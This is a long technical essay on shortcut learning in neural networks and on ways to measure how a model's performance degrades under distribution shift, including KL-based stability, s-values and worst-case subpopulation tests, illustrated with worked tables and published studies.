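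"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned to classify objects by their position. Classifying by shape would have worked just as well in training, and so would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller, so the data gave the network no reason to favour shape. A convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere in an image, could not have used the position shortcut.

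Geirhos and colleagues also describe a real model that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had higher rates than others.

Training adjusts a model step by step to reduce its loss on the training cases. If pneumonia is common at one hospital, a model can quickly reduce its loss by responding to that hospital's token. The token always looks the same, so it is easier to detect than faint and varied signs of disease. Once the model gets most cases right this way, the remaining loss is small, and further training does little to teach it what disease looks like in the lungs. A random test set comes from the same hospitals, so the token helps predict pneumonia there too. The model's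 reliance on the token shows up only when the token is no longer associated with the same rate of disease.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that, in a simple case, a two-layer network learns a shortcut before the true rule. Each input is a list of values that are either +1 or −1. The correct answer depends on whether the first two values are the same or different, so neither is informative on its own. The third value is a shortcut that matches the answer in most cases. The network learns this shortcut exponentially fast. As its confidence grows on the cases where the shortcut works, learning slows, and the network makes little progress on the true rule.

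The main theorem applies when the share of cases that contradict the shortcut shrinks towards zero as the lists get longer. The network's accuracy then approaches 100% on cases that fit the shortcut and 0% on cases that contradict it, even with roughly as many examples as the same kind of network would need to learn the true rule without the shortcut.

### When a temporary feature reverses

A linear model with two inputs is enough to calculate how much performance drops when the data changes. Suppose the correct answer Y is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The lasting feature is L = Y + noise in every setting. The temporary feature is T = cY + noise, where c is 1 in training but may change later. The two noise terms are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1. In training, L and T are equally informative, and each has a correlation of about 0.71 with Y.

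The model calculates aL + bT and answers +1 if the result is positive and −1 if it is negative. When Y is +1, this score has an average of a + bc and a standard deviation of √(a² + b²). The model is wrong when the score falls below zero, so

error rate = Φ(−(a + bc) / √(a² + b²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The error rate is the same when Y is −1. If T's association with the answer disappears, c becomes 0. If it reverses, c becomes −1 and the correlation becomes −0.71.

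| Weight on L | Weight on T | Error in training and testing | Error if the association disappears | Error if it reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 9.0% | 18.6% | 32.7% |
| 1 | 1 | 7.9% | 24.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 2 | 9.0% | 32.7% | 67.3% |
| 0 | 1 | 15.9% | 50.0% | 84.1% |

A model that weights L twice as heavily as T and a model that does the opposite both have a test error of 9.0%. After the reversal, one errs on 33% of cases and the other on 67%. A model that weights L and T equally has the lowest possible error on the training distribution, 7.9%, but does no better than chance after the reversal.

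Only the model that ignores T is unaffected, and its test error is twice that of the best model. A developer who selects by test score will therefore choose a model that relies on T. T does help to predict the answer in the training data, so relying on it there isn't a mistake.

### Prediction disagreement

Prediction disagreement, or churn, is the share of cases on which two models give different answers. On a yes-or-no task, two models disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other is wrong. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂, then

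disagreement = e₁ + e₂ − 2 × (share of cases that both get wrong)

Two models that each err on 10% of cases may make exactly the same errors and never disagree. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 18% of cases. If they have no errors in common, they disagree on 20%. In that last case, a lender that replaced one model with the other would change its decision on 200 of every 1,000 applicants, with no change in accuracy.

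Even when there are more than two possible answers, the rate at which two models disagree can't exceed the sum of their error rates, because two models that are both right give the same answer. The ResNet-50 networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained had an error rate of about 24% on ordinary test images, and pairs of them disagreed on an average of 16.0% of those images. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and surroundings, they disagreed on 50.9%, so their average error rate there was at least half that, or about 25%. This calculation doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it gives only a lower limit, because models that share errors can agree and still be wrong.

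For some inputs, a model's prediction depends largely on the random seed used in training. The 60,000 CIFAR-10 networks in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* averaged about 94% accuracy, with little variation between them, but 36.2% of them classified one particular image correctly. If a loan application were classified this inconsistently, the applicant's result would depend on which training run the lender used.

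### Two ways to measure the same temperature

Disagreement is a bigger problem when people treat a model's output as a measurement. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Indrė Žliobaitė trained two linear models to estimate air temperature from other sensors. Both models used two measures of humidity. One also used sensors for carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides, and the other used sensors for hydrocarbons and nitrogen dioxide. Žliobaitė fitted them to the first 60% of the record, skipped the next 20% and tested them on the rest. The gap allowed time for the relation between sensor readings and temperature to change.

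The models performed similarly on the usual measures. Their average squared errors were similar in both periods, and they were similarly well calibrated, meaning the temperature ranges they gave contained the true value about as often as they should. When Žliobaitė added random noise to the inputs, their errors grew at similar rates. But on the later data, the difference between their estimates depended on the true temperature instead of varying randomly around zero.

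Two models can have the same average error and still give different readings. Suppose one temperature model reads 2 degrees too high on hot days and 2 degrees too low on cold days, and another does the reverse. Both have an average squared error of 4, yet their readings always differ by 4 degrees. The first model overstates the difference between hot and cold days by 4 degrees, and the second understates it by 4, so a scientist studying seasonal change would reach different conclusions depending on the model.

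Žliobaitė's experiment covers only two models and one dataset, and the models differ because they have different sensors, not because of a random seed. Žliobaitė reports disagreement only for the later period, so the experiment can't show how much of it came from the shift. But it does show that two models can have similar accuracy, calibration and robustness to noise and still give systematically different estimates.

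Žliobaitė recommends training several versions of a model, comparing their outputs, and preferring models that agree with one another even if they are slightly less accurate. Agreement is only partial evidence, since models that all rely on the same shortcut will also agree. Žliobaitė accepts that models that fail this test may still be useful for prediction or ranking.

### Whether more data or larger models solve the problem

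More data from the same source would not help in the L and T example. With unlimited training data, an ordinary linear classifier would converge to equal weights, which are the best choice for the training distribution but useless after the reversal.

Training data from a setting where T is reversed would reduce the error after a reversal. If T is reversed in 10% of the training cases, a least-squares fit gives T about 0.59 times the weight of L. The error rate after a full reversal then falls from 50% to 36%, while the error rate in the original setting rises from 7.9% to 8.6%. If T is reversed in half the training cases, the model gives T no weight and is wrong on 15.9% of cases in both settings.

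LaBonte and Muthukumar found a similar contrast in neural networks. When the cases that contradict the shortcut become vanishingly rare, one version of their theorem shows that the network fails to learn the true rule even with far more training data than that rule would need on its own. When those cases keep a constant share of the data, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule. It also keeps the shortcut, and separate parts of the network end up responding to each.

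In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues argued that very large datasets still contain systematic biases, and so offer shortcuts. D'Amour and Heller give some evidence that scale alone is not enough. They describe a larger image model, pre-trained on 300 million images. Its results on corrupted images varied with the seed in a similar way, even though only the fine-tuning seed changed.

Larger models can also be less consistent. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, a 2018 language model, 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The estimated standard deviation in true accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. The difference may be due more to fine-tuning than to size, since earlier work suggested that training the larger model for longer in smaller steps would make its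 results more consistent.

Jordan's other experiments show that some changes to training help, at least on data without distribution shift. Increasing passes through the CIFAR-10 training data from 4 to 64 reduced the standard deviation in true accuracy from 0.52 points to 0.033. Variety in the data mattered as well as quantity. Removing 80% of the training images lowered average accuracy to about 87.5%, and so did keeping all the images but no longer randomly flipping, shifting or partly covering them. But the variance between runs was 3.5 times as large in the second case.

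Evidence on more recent models is also mixed. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tests 15 large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 124 kinds of misleading association that occur in realistic tasks. Even the best models available at the time often relied on these associations. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples helped with kinds of association not included in the fine-tuning, so the models had learned something more general than a list of exceptions. But their overall performance fell. One possible reason, as with the model that has weights on L and T, is that a feature that is misleading in some cases can be useful in most others. Newer models may do better, and comparing these 15 models can't isolate the effect of size, because they also differ in training data and methods.

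The value of more data therefore depends on whether it includes enough cases where the shortcut fails. For the pneumonia model, those cases are X-rays from hospitals where the same token is associated with a different rate of pneumonia. More X-rays from the original hospitals would only make the association look more reliable.

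## The smallest change in the data mix that breaks a model

A test score can't show which of several equally accurate models will fail in production, and labelled data from the new setting may not exist yet. But developers can use the data they have to calculate how far the distribution would have to shift before a model's performance became unacceptable. In *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) group stability with other properties that developers can study without data from the new distribution, and add that evaluation is generally harder without such data.

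In *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, Hongseok Namkoong, Yuanzhe Ma and Peter Glynn use KL divergence to measure stability, the size of the smallest harmful shift. They credit earlier researchers with proposing this measure, and their main results concern how accurately it can be estimated.

### Finding the smallest harmful shift

Suppose a population consists of several groups. If p is a group's share under the observed distribution P and q is its share under another distribution Q, then

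KL(Q, P) = sum over groups of q × log(q / p)

where log is the natural logarithm. The result is zero if the two distributions are the same, and infinite if Q contains any kind of case that P lacks. Let R be the loss on a case and y the limit. Stability is then

I(y) = the smallest KL(Q, P) among all Q whose average loss is at least y

Much of the work on robustness fixes the size of the shift and calculates the worst average loss that a shift of that size could cause. Namkoong and colleagues instead set a limit on the loss and look for the smallest shift that reaches it, arguing that a limit on the loss is easier to choose. An engineer usually knows what error rate or cost would be unacceptable, but few people can say whether a KL divergence of 0.1 is large. Namkoong and colleagues compare their approach to an old argument that smoking causes lung cancer. Researchers found this credible because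 a hidden cause, such as an unrecorded hormone, would have had to be unrealistically strong to explain the data.

There are infinitely many distributions Q to search. A result published by Donsker and Varadhan in 1976 reduces the problem to a search over one number, λ:

I(y) = maximum over λ of [λy − log E(exp(λR))]

where E is the average over P. The formula applies when y lies between the current average loss and the largest possible loss.

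To see why it works, choose any λ of zero or more. Multiply the weight of every case by exp(λR), then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. This gives a "tilted" distribution. The KL divergence of any Q from the tilted distribution can't be negative, and writing that out gives

KL(Q, P) ≥ λ × (average loss under Q) − log E(exp(λR))

So if the average loss under Q is at least y, KL(Q, P) is at least λy − log E(exp(λR)). Each value of λ gives a lower bound on the size of a harmful shift. The two sides are equal when Q is the tilted distribution, so the best λ is the one that gives the tilted distribution an average loss of exactly y. That average rises with λ, so a computer can find the best λ by repeatedly halving a search range, keeping the upper half if the average loss at the midpoint is too low and the lower half if it is too high.

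The exponential weights come from the logarithm in the KL divergence. Moving a little weight onto a case raises the average loss in proportion to the loss on that case. It also raises the KL divergence, by an amount that increases with the logarithm of the factor by which the case's weight has already grown. In the harmful mix with the smallest KL divergence, these two effects balance for every case, so the logarithm of the factor increases linearly with the loss. The factor itself therefore increases exponentially, and the mix concentrates on the cases the model handles worst.

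### How the loss and the grouping affect the result

Models S and U from the earlier example both err on 10% of test cases, but only Model U does worse on group B, which makes up a tenth of the data. We set the maximum acceptable error rate at 20%.

If R is simply 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the share of wrong answers has to rise from 10% to 20%, and the smallest shift that achieves this has a KL divergence of

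0.2 × log(0.2 / 0.1) + 0.8 × log(0.8 / 0.9) = 0.044

Both models have this stability. The formula depends only on the overall error rate, so for a given limit this version of stability ranks models exactly as the test score does.

It also allows shifts that change more than the mix of inputs. For example, two loan applicants may fill in identical forms, but only one repays. The worst mix gives more weight to whichever applicant the model got wrong, which changes the relation between inputs and answers.

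Let R be the conditional risk of the group a case belongs to. For Model U, R is 0.05 for everyone in A and 0.55 for everyone in B, so the only shifts that matter are changes in the shares of A and B. The table shows the search for λ.

| λ | Weight of a B case relative to an A case | Share of B | Model U's error rate | λy − log E(exp(λR)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 10% | 10.0% | 0 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 15% | 12.7% | 0.087 |
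| 2 | 2.7 | 23% | 16.6% | 0.141 |
| 2.7 | 3.9 | 30% | 20.0% | 0.154 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 45% | 27.5% | 0.106 |

The maximum is 0.154, at the point where B has grown from 10% to 30% of the population. Model S has an error rate of 10% for every mix of A and B. The expression in the last column becomes 0.2λ − 0.1λ, which grows without limit, so the stability of Model S is infinite.

Grouping cases can raise the measured stability, as it did for Model U, but can't lower it, because it only reduces the set of shifts considered. Splitting groups more finely has the opposite effect. Suppose Model U is always wrong on one half of the people in group B and wrong on 10% of the other half. Treating these halves as separate groups, which makes three groups instead of two, lowers the stability of Model U from 0.154 to 0.077, although the model and the data are the same. A stability figure therefore depends on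 the loss and the grouping as well as the model, and it can reveal only weaknesses that differ between the chosen groups.

When the limit is only slightly above the current risk, stability is roughly

(y − risk)² / (2 × variance of R)

Model U's conditional risks have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, while Model S's don't vary. When a model's conditional risks vary widely, a small shift in the mix is enough to push it over the limit. Such a model is also likely to have high volatility if the mix varies from place to place.

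If m cases are drawn at random from P, the chance that their average loss reaches y is at most exp(−m × I(y)), where I(y) is the stability. With a stability of 0.044, the chance that a model with a 10% error rate gets at least 20 of 100 cases wrong is at most 1.2% (the exact figure is about 0.2%). With a stability of 0.154, the chance that at least 30 of 100 cases come from group B is at most about two in ten million, so a production batch with that many B cases would be strong evidence of a real shift.

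### A test on health survey data

Namkoong and colleagues tested the measure on the US National Health Interview Survey. They imagined an analyst in 2015 predicting, from 396 variables, whether a low-income person has visited a doctor's office in the past two weeks. They trained three models: logistic regression, a random forest (which averages many separately trained decision trees) and LightGBM (which adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of earlier trees). They then used the survey's 2016–2018 data to check how each model would have performed in later years.

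The researchers grouped people by a short list of core variables, such as sex, education, working hours and hospital visits. There were too many combinations of these variables to count errors in each one, so they trained an auxiliary model to predict, from the core variables alone, how likely the main model was to be wrong, and used its predictions as R. The main model will look more stable than it is if the auxiliary model misses real differences between people, and less stable if the auxiliary model fits noise.

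The limit was an error rate of 44%, about three times LightGBM's test error.

| Model | Test error, 2015 | Stability by core variables | Stability from the error rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 14.87% | 0.638 | 0.244 |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.965 | 0.240 |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.709 | 0.234 |

The figures for stability by core variables come from the December 2022 version of the paper. The June 2024 version reports the same test errors but shows stability only in graphs. The values in the last column come from applying the formula for right-or-wrong loss to the test errors. The models rank in the same order there as they do on the test, with LightGBM first, but LightGBM ranks last when the data is grouped by core variables.

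In the later years, LightGBM's accuracy fell substantially while the other two models held steady. Its AUC was also worse, so a badly placed cut-off between "yes" and "no" doesn't fully explain the drop. As mentioned earlier, LightGBM relied too heavily on the number of home visits by healthcare staff.

The measure did worse at comparing the other two models. Logistic regression scored much higher on stability than the random forest, yet the two performed similarly in later years. The random forest's score was closer to that of LightGBM, the model that failed. Namkoong and colleagues concluded that the measure may be too conservative for such fine comparisons.

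Their 2024 version leads with a longer list of 16 core variables. LightGBM is again the least stable model, across a range of limits, and the researchers now use the original list to illustrate the method's limitations. But they had already published the later years' results when they introduced the longer list, so its success is little evidence that an analyst in 2015 would have chosen it. They leave how to choose the variables to future research.

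The grouping seems to matter at least as much as the KL divergence. The researchers also tried conditional value at risk, a finance measure that averages the loss over a chosen share of the worst cases. When they applied it to each model's cross-entropy loss, which heavily penalises confident wrong answers, LightGBM appeared much more stable than logistic regression, the opposite of what happened. The measure correctly predicted the models' robustness when they applied it to the conditional risks instead.

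### A test on a simulated queue

Stability also applies to systems that make decisions rather than predictions. Namkoong and colleagues simulated a server that handles three types of job, where the cost of each job grows with the square of the time it spends waiting and being served. They compared three ways of choosing the next job: first come, first served; a neural network trained in the simulation; and a simple rule based on how fast a job's cost is rising and how quickly the server can finish it. They set the limit at a total cost of 3,721, about twice the network's average.

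| Policy | Average cost | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 1,929 | 0.212 |
| Neural network | 1,862 | 0.157 |
| First come, first served | 2,346 | 0.039 |

The network had the lowest average cost under the conditions it was trained for, but the simple rule was more stable. The researchers then simulated five changes, including a sudden surge in arrivals and a gradual slowdown in service, and found the simple rule considerably more robust than the network. They caution that stability may not be informative when the actual shift doesn't resemble the worst case.

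The ranking of the policies is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them. The 2022 version gave stabilities of 0.236, 0.225 and 0.108 for the same three policies and the same limit, so the simple rule's lead over the network was much smaller than in the later version, although average costs were within 2% of the later ones. Stability depends on rare, high-cost simulation runs, which have little effect on the average.

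### The s-value

Suyash Gupta and Dominik Rothenhäusler apply the same idea to statistical findings in *The s-value*. A study might find that a training programme raises earnings, and a reader may want to know how different another population would have to be for the effect to vanish. They define

s = exp(−smallest KL(Q, P) that makes the estimate zero)

The s-value runs from 0 to 1. A value near 1 means that a tiny shift can erase the finding, so a high s-value indicates instability, the opposite of a high I(y). Model U's grouped result of 0.154 becomes an s-value of 0.86, and Model S's infinite stability becomes 0.

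Unlike an s-value, a p-value reflects only sampling uncertainty. Suppose that a treatment's effects on individuals follow a normal distribution whose mean is a tenth of its standard deviation. If a study could measure each person's effect, 10,000 participants would put the average effect ten standard errors above zero, and the p-value would be tiny. The s-value is exp(−0.1² / 2) = 0.995 however many people take part. The average effect is certainly positive in this population, but it could be zero in a slightly different one.

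The preprint of *The s-value* illustrates this with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973. A straight line fitted to any of them has a slope of 0.5 and a p-value of 0.00217, although their graphs look very different. Gupta and Rothenhäusler calculated how far each dataset would have to shift for the slope to become zero.

| Dataset | Shape | s-value, any shift | s-value, only the mix of X changes |
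|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Points scattered around a line | 0.465 | 0 |
| 2 | Smooth curve that rises and then falls | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Straight line with one outlier | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | All points but one at the same X | 0 | 0 |

In dataset 1, the average relation between X and Y is roughly a straight line, so changing the mix of X doesn't alter the slope. The fitted line flattens only if the shift favours high points on the left and low points on the right. In dataset 2, giving more weight to large values of X also flattens the line, because the curve falls there. In dataset 4, the isolated point lies above and to the right of all the others, so the line rises in every mix that includes it.

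The general s-value for dataset 3 should be above zero by the paper's definition. The outlier is at X = 13 and the point at X = 14 is much lower, so a line fitted to a mix made up almost entirely of those two points slopes downward. A less extreme mix must therefore give a flat line. Gupta and Rothenhäusler warn that one of their estimators gives only a lower bound, and that an estimate near zero from it doesn't guarantee stability.

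A more practical example uses data on 722 people whom a US employment programme in the 1970s randomly assigned to a treatment or a control group. The programme raised 1978 earnings by an estimated $820, with a standard error of $492. Gupta and Rothenhäusler let the mix of one variable change at a time and found s-values of 0.97 for age, 0.96 for earlier earnings, 0.91 for education and 0 for marital status. They then estimated the effect separately in two parts of the data with different kinds of participants, and found a gain of $1,637 in one and a loss of $848 in the other, with standard errors of about $660. Both estimates are imprecise, but the difference between them is more than two and a half times its standard error.

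In their preprint, Gupta and Rothenhäusler recommend treating s-values above 0.6 as a sign of instability. They base this on their experience rather than on a derivation or a systematic study, and they say that thresholds should generally depend on how much shift a user expects. The main text of the version published in 2023 doesn't include the rule. It describes estimates with s-values above 0.85 as unstable and refers readers to Devaux and Egami, who base their thresholds on how survey datasets differ from one another in practice.

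The health survey shows why a fixed threshold is risky. LightGBM's stability of 0.638 corresponds to an s-value of 0.53, so the 0.6 rule would not have flagged the one model that later failed. A limit stricter than 44% would have given a higher s-value. Gupta and Rothenhäusler also meant the rule for estimates that might change sign, not for error rates that might cross a limit.

### How much data an estimate needs

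Developers have only a sample from the distribution P, so they estimate E(exp(λR)) by averaging exp(λR) over the sample. If the loss is bounded, as an error rate is, four times as much data halves the error of the stability estimate. Losses such as waiting times have no upper bound, and estimates of their stability can improve far more slowly.

Namkoong and colleagues analyse losses for which the chance of exceeding t falls roughly like exp(−σt). With a sample of n cases, the error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to

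n^(−α/(σy)), if σy is greater than 2α

apart from logarithmic factors. Here α is a number between ½ and 1 that describes the shape of the distribution. If σ is 1 and α is 0.8, a limit of 4 gives an exponent of −0.2, and halving the error takes 32 times as much data. A higher limit makes matters worse, because the result then depends on a few extreme losses that a sample may not contain.

The researchers prove that no other estimator can improve on the rate by more than logarithmic factors. In the queueing study, their estimator was also far more accurate than one that first estimates a smooth curve for the distribution of costs. The difficulty comes from the question itself, so developers can avoid it only by choosing a less extreme limit or collecting more data.

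Stability estimates can also be unreliable with bounded losses if the group with the high error rate is rare. Suppose a model errs on 90% of cases in a group that makes up 0.1% of the population, and on 10% of everyone else. With a limit of 20% on the average error rate, its true stability is 0.49. A random sample of 500 cases has a 61% chance of including nobody from the rare group, which makes the estimate infinite. With one person from the group the estimate is 0.40, and with two it is 0.32. These figures assume the developers know both error rates exactly, which they wouldn't. Namkoong and colleagues say their approach works best with diverse data, and suggest combining it with efforts to collect such data.

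### Unfamiliar cases and implausible mixes

The search for the smallest harmful shift excludes any shift that introduces a kind of case absent from the original data, because the KL divergence of such a shift is infinite. If group C first appears in production, Model U's stability of 0.154 gives no information about how the model will handle it.

Namkoong and colleagues reply that this matters less than it seems, because they measure the shift in the loss rather than in the inputs. A new kind of job may reach the server, but the loss on a busy day will probably still fall within the range that the simulation produced. The reply is convincing for the queue, and it also holds for right-or-wrong loss, since an answer about a member of group C is still either right or wrong. With right-or-wrong loss, however, stability depends only on the overall error rate. The grouped version can distinguish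 Model S from Model U, but it has no conditional risk for an unobserved group.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler acknowledge the restriction and suggest other distances for such cases, including total variation. In an experiment that transferred results from red wines to white, they had to add a few white wines to the red-wine data to make the two distributions overlap.

The smallest harmful shift may also be one that would never happen. The calculation gives more weight to whichever cases have the highest loss, regardless of what could cause such a change. With 16 core variables, it could give more weight to people who work full time and also spend many nights in hospital. Both papers note that the worst case can be too pessimistic and suggest allowing only chosen variables to shift, as *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* does. Gupta and Rothenhäusler also mention treating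 shifts as random instead of assuming the worst.

Pessimism does less harm if developers read the result as a lower bound. No change in the shares of A and B with a KL divergence below 0.154 can push Model U past 20% if its error rate within each group stays the same. A lender that has seen B's share move between 8% and 13% has some reason for confidence. If the result is low, the lender can check whether group B could plausibly reach 30%, its share in the worst mix.

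### A useless model can look stable

Stability measures how much a model's performance could change, and the performance of a model that ignores its inputs may change little. A model that guesses by coin flip has a 50% error rate in every group, so changing the mix of groups can't change its overall error rate.

If the limit were set relative to each model's own error rate, models with high error rates would look more stable. With right-or-wrong loss, the smallest shift that doubles an error rate of 1% has a KL divergence of 0.004, compared with 0.044 for an error rate of 10% and 0.693 for 50%, the error rate of guessing by coin flip.

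Namkoong and colleagues avoid this by applying the same absolute limit to every model they compare. With a limit of 20%, coin-flipping fails before any shift occurs. They also present stability as a complement to average performance, so a developer would see coin-flipping's 50% error rate alongside its stability.

These precautions don't always work. Suppose A and B are groups of patients, and 10% of each group have a disease. A program that labels every patient healthy, like the earlier one that labeled every X-ray "no pneumonia", is wrong about 10% of A and 10% of B. It has the same error rate and infinite stability as Model S, but it never detects the disease.

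Grouping patients by the correct answer instead shows the problem. The program's error rate equals the prevalence, so it reaches the limit when the prevalence doubles, which gives the program a stability of 0.044. The medical test described earlier, which misses 20% of ill people and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones, would reach an error rate of 20% only if everyone were ill, so its stability is log(10), or 2.30.

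A hospital would also want a loss that counts missed patients separately from false alarms. Namkoong and colleagues make a similar point about systems with several goals, such as customer satisfaction and long-term revenue on an online platform. Stability on one goal doesn't guarantee stability on another, and they leave measuring several at once to future work.

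## Worst-case tests for chosen kinds of change

To rule out implausible shifts, an analyst can allow only some parts of the distribution to change. For example, when a hospital adopts new rules for ordering blood tests, staff expect a change in which patients get tested, but not in how old the hospital's patients are. The analyst can then hold the patient population fixed and search only for harmful changes in who gets tested.

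This restriction can change the result considerably. In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, Adarsh Subbaswamy, Roy Adams and Suchi Saria searched for the 60% of patients on whom a real diagnostic model did worst. The ages in this group differed substantially from those in the full data when they let the patients' characteristics vary freely, but stayed the same when they let only the test orders vary.

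### The worst subpopulation of a given size

The method of Subbaswamy and colleagues needs a trained model and a set of test cases with correct answers. The analyst sorts the variables into those that stay fixed (Z), those that may change (W) and the rest (V). The distribution is then a product of three factors:

P(Z) × P(W given Z) × P(V given W and Z)

Only the middle factor may change. The analyst also chooses a share of the population, such as 20%. The method finds the 20% of cases with the highest average loss, selecting them by Z and W alone and keeping the distribution of Z the same as in the full data. In effect, it takes the worst 20% within each kind of patient that Z defines.

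In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients, a model diagnoses a disease. Doctors mostly order tests for people who are ill, so the model treats a test order as a sign of disease.

| Patients | Number | Model's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, tested | 80 | 10% |
| Ill, not tested | 20 | 60% |
| Healthy, tested | 90 | 30% |
| Healthy, not tested | 810 | 2% |

Let Z be whether a patient is ill and W be whether a doctor ordered the test. Every worst-case group then has the same share of ill patients as the full population, 10%, and differs only in how often doctors ordered the test for ill and healthy patients.

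| Share of patients kept | Ill patients tested | Healthy patients tested | Model's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 10% | 6.3% |
| 50% | 60% | 20% | 9.8% |
| 20% | 0% | 50% | 20.4% |
| 10% | 0% | 100% | 33.0% |

Without the condition on Z, the worst 20% would have an error rate of 23.6%, but half of them would be ill. That error rate would mostly reflect an epidemic, which a new testing policy can't cause.

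The figures apply to a change in testing policy only if Z includes everything else that influenced both the test orders and the model's errors. Suppose doctors tend to test people who look pale, and nobody records paleness. The healthy people they test will be unusually pale, so the model's error rate on them may differ from its error rate on healthy people if doctors tested everyone.

An analyst can count the errors in each group when there are two yes-or-no variables, but with dozens of variables most combinations are too rare to count, so Subbaswamy and colleagues fit two auxiliary models. One predicts the diagnostic model's loss from Z and W. The other predicts the cut-off for the worst 20% of cases at each value of Z. Averaging the predicted losses above the cut-off would give a biased answer, because flexible models learn slowly and tend to smooth over extremes.

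Their "debiased" estimator reduces this problem in two ways. It splits the data into parts and scores each part with auxiliary models fitted to the others, so no model scores a case it was fitted to. It then adds the average of actual minus predicted loss among the selected cases to the estimate. If the predicted error rate for these cases is 30% and the actual rate is 35%, the correction adds 5 percentage points. Small errors in the cut-off have little effect on the estimate, because the cases they affect have predicted losses close to the cut-off.

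Under the researchers' assumptions, four times as much data halves the error of the estimate, and the method also gives valid confidence intervals. The auxiliary models can improve more slowly with added data, but if they never approach the true values, the estimate won't approach its true value either.

### A test on two hospitals

Subbaswamy and colleagues applied the method to models that diagnose sepsis. The data covered 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital, Hospital A, over four years, and 2.1% of the patients had sepsis. The researchers held demographics and disease status fixed, let decisions to order a laboratory test vary, and evaluated the models on 10,000 held-out patients.

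Data from Hospital B provided a check on the estimates. Hospital B belonged to the same network as Hospital A and had similar patients, but it ordered the test for 23% of them, compared with 11% at A. Among the worst-case 39% of Hospital A's patients, the testing rate was also 23%. A model developed at A was less accurate at B, where its accuracy was close to the estimate for that 39% and well within the 95% confidence interval.

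This is encouraging, but the method predicts only that accuracy at B should be no lower than the worst case. The two need not match, and one pair of hospitals can't show how often they would. The researchers also used B's testing rate to choose the estimate for comparison, so an analyst at A without that figure would not have known which estimate to use.

The researchers also compared two random forests trained on the same data, one of them designed to withstand changes in test ordering. The robust version's advantage grew as the worst-case group shrank, and was statistically significant for groups of 10% or less. The ordinary version did worse where test orders had little correlation with sepsis. Subbaswamy and colleagues concluded that its performance would get worse in hospitals that test widely instead of selectively, though even doubling the testing rate lowered it only slightly. The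 ordinary version also beat qSOFA, a simple bedside warning score, in worst-case groups of every size.

The loss was the error rate, which is a weak measure for a condition as rare as sepsis. A program that never diagnosed sepsis would be about 97.9% accurate in every worst-case group, because the method keeps the proportion of people with sepsis fixed. The evaluation data also included only about 210 people with sepsis, and a worst-case group of 10% would contain about 21 of them, so a test that focused on missed cases would need far more patients.

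The method can't evaluate events that never occur in the data. For example, Subbaswamy and colleagues note that it can't use emergency department records to judge how a model would perform in intensive care.

### Small changes to a causal mechanism

Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, object that it is hard to choose a plausible size for the subpopulation. In their own testing example, the worst 20% was a subpopulation in which doctors tested every healthy patient and no sick ones, which no hospital would do. The worst 10% in the invented hospital has the same pattern.

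In this method, a shift is a change in a causal mechanism, the process that produces one variable from others. For example, the mechanism for test orders is how likely doctors are to order a test for a patient of a given age and disease status. The analyst chooses which mechanisms can change, how they can change and by how much. The method then finds the most harmful change within those limits and estimates the loss it would cause.

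For a yes-or-no variable, the change applies to the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the original probability. A uniform change in testing adds the same number δ to every patient's log-odds. In the invented hospital, it has these effects:

| δ | Ill patients tested | Healthy patients tested | Actual error rate | Second-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 60% | 4% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
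| 1 | 92% | 23% | 9.1% | 8.9% |
| 2 | 97% | 45% | 14.3% | 13.8% |
| 4 | almost 100% | 86% | 24.5% | 30.5% |

A preprint of *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* explains why log-odds are a useful scale. Raising a probability by 10 percentage points may be realistic if it starts at 60%, but not if it starts at 0.01%. Adding 0.4 to the log-odds raises 60% to about 69%, but raises 0.01% to only about 0.015%. The preprint also proves that each achievable overall testing rate corresponds to exactly one value of δ. An analyst can therefore specify a fall in the testing rate from 20% to 15%, which is more intuitive for most people than a change in log-odds, and let a computer find δ.

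One way to estimate the loss after a shift is to reweight the existing cases. With δ = 1, doctors would test healthy patients 2.3 times as often, so each tested healthy patient in the data counts 2.3 times. This works well for one small change, but when several mechanisms change at once, the weights multiply. If five changes each double the probability of what happened to one patient, that patient counts 32 times, and the estimate may depend on a few patients.

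Searching for the worst shift makes this problem worse. The estimated loss can have many peaks as δ varies, and finding the highest is computationally hard in general. A search also tends to choose shifts whose estimated loss is too high by chance, just as the best of many noisy test scores tends to be a lucky one.

Thams and colleagues avoid both problems with a second-order approximation:

risk after the shift ≈ current risk + slope × δ + ½ × curvature × δ²

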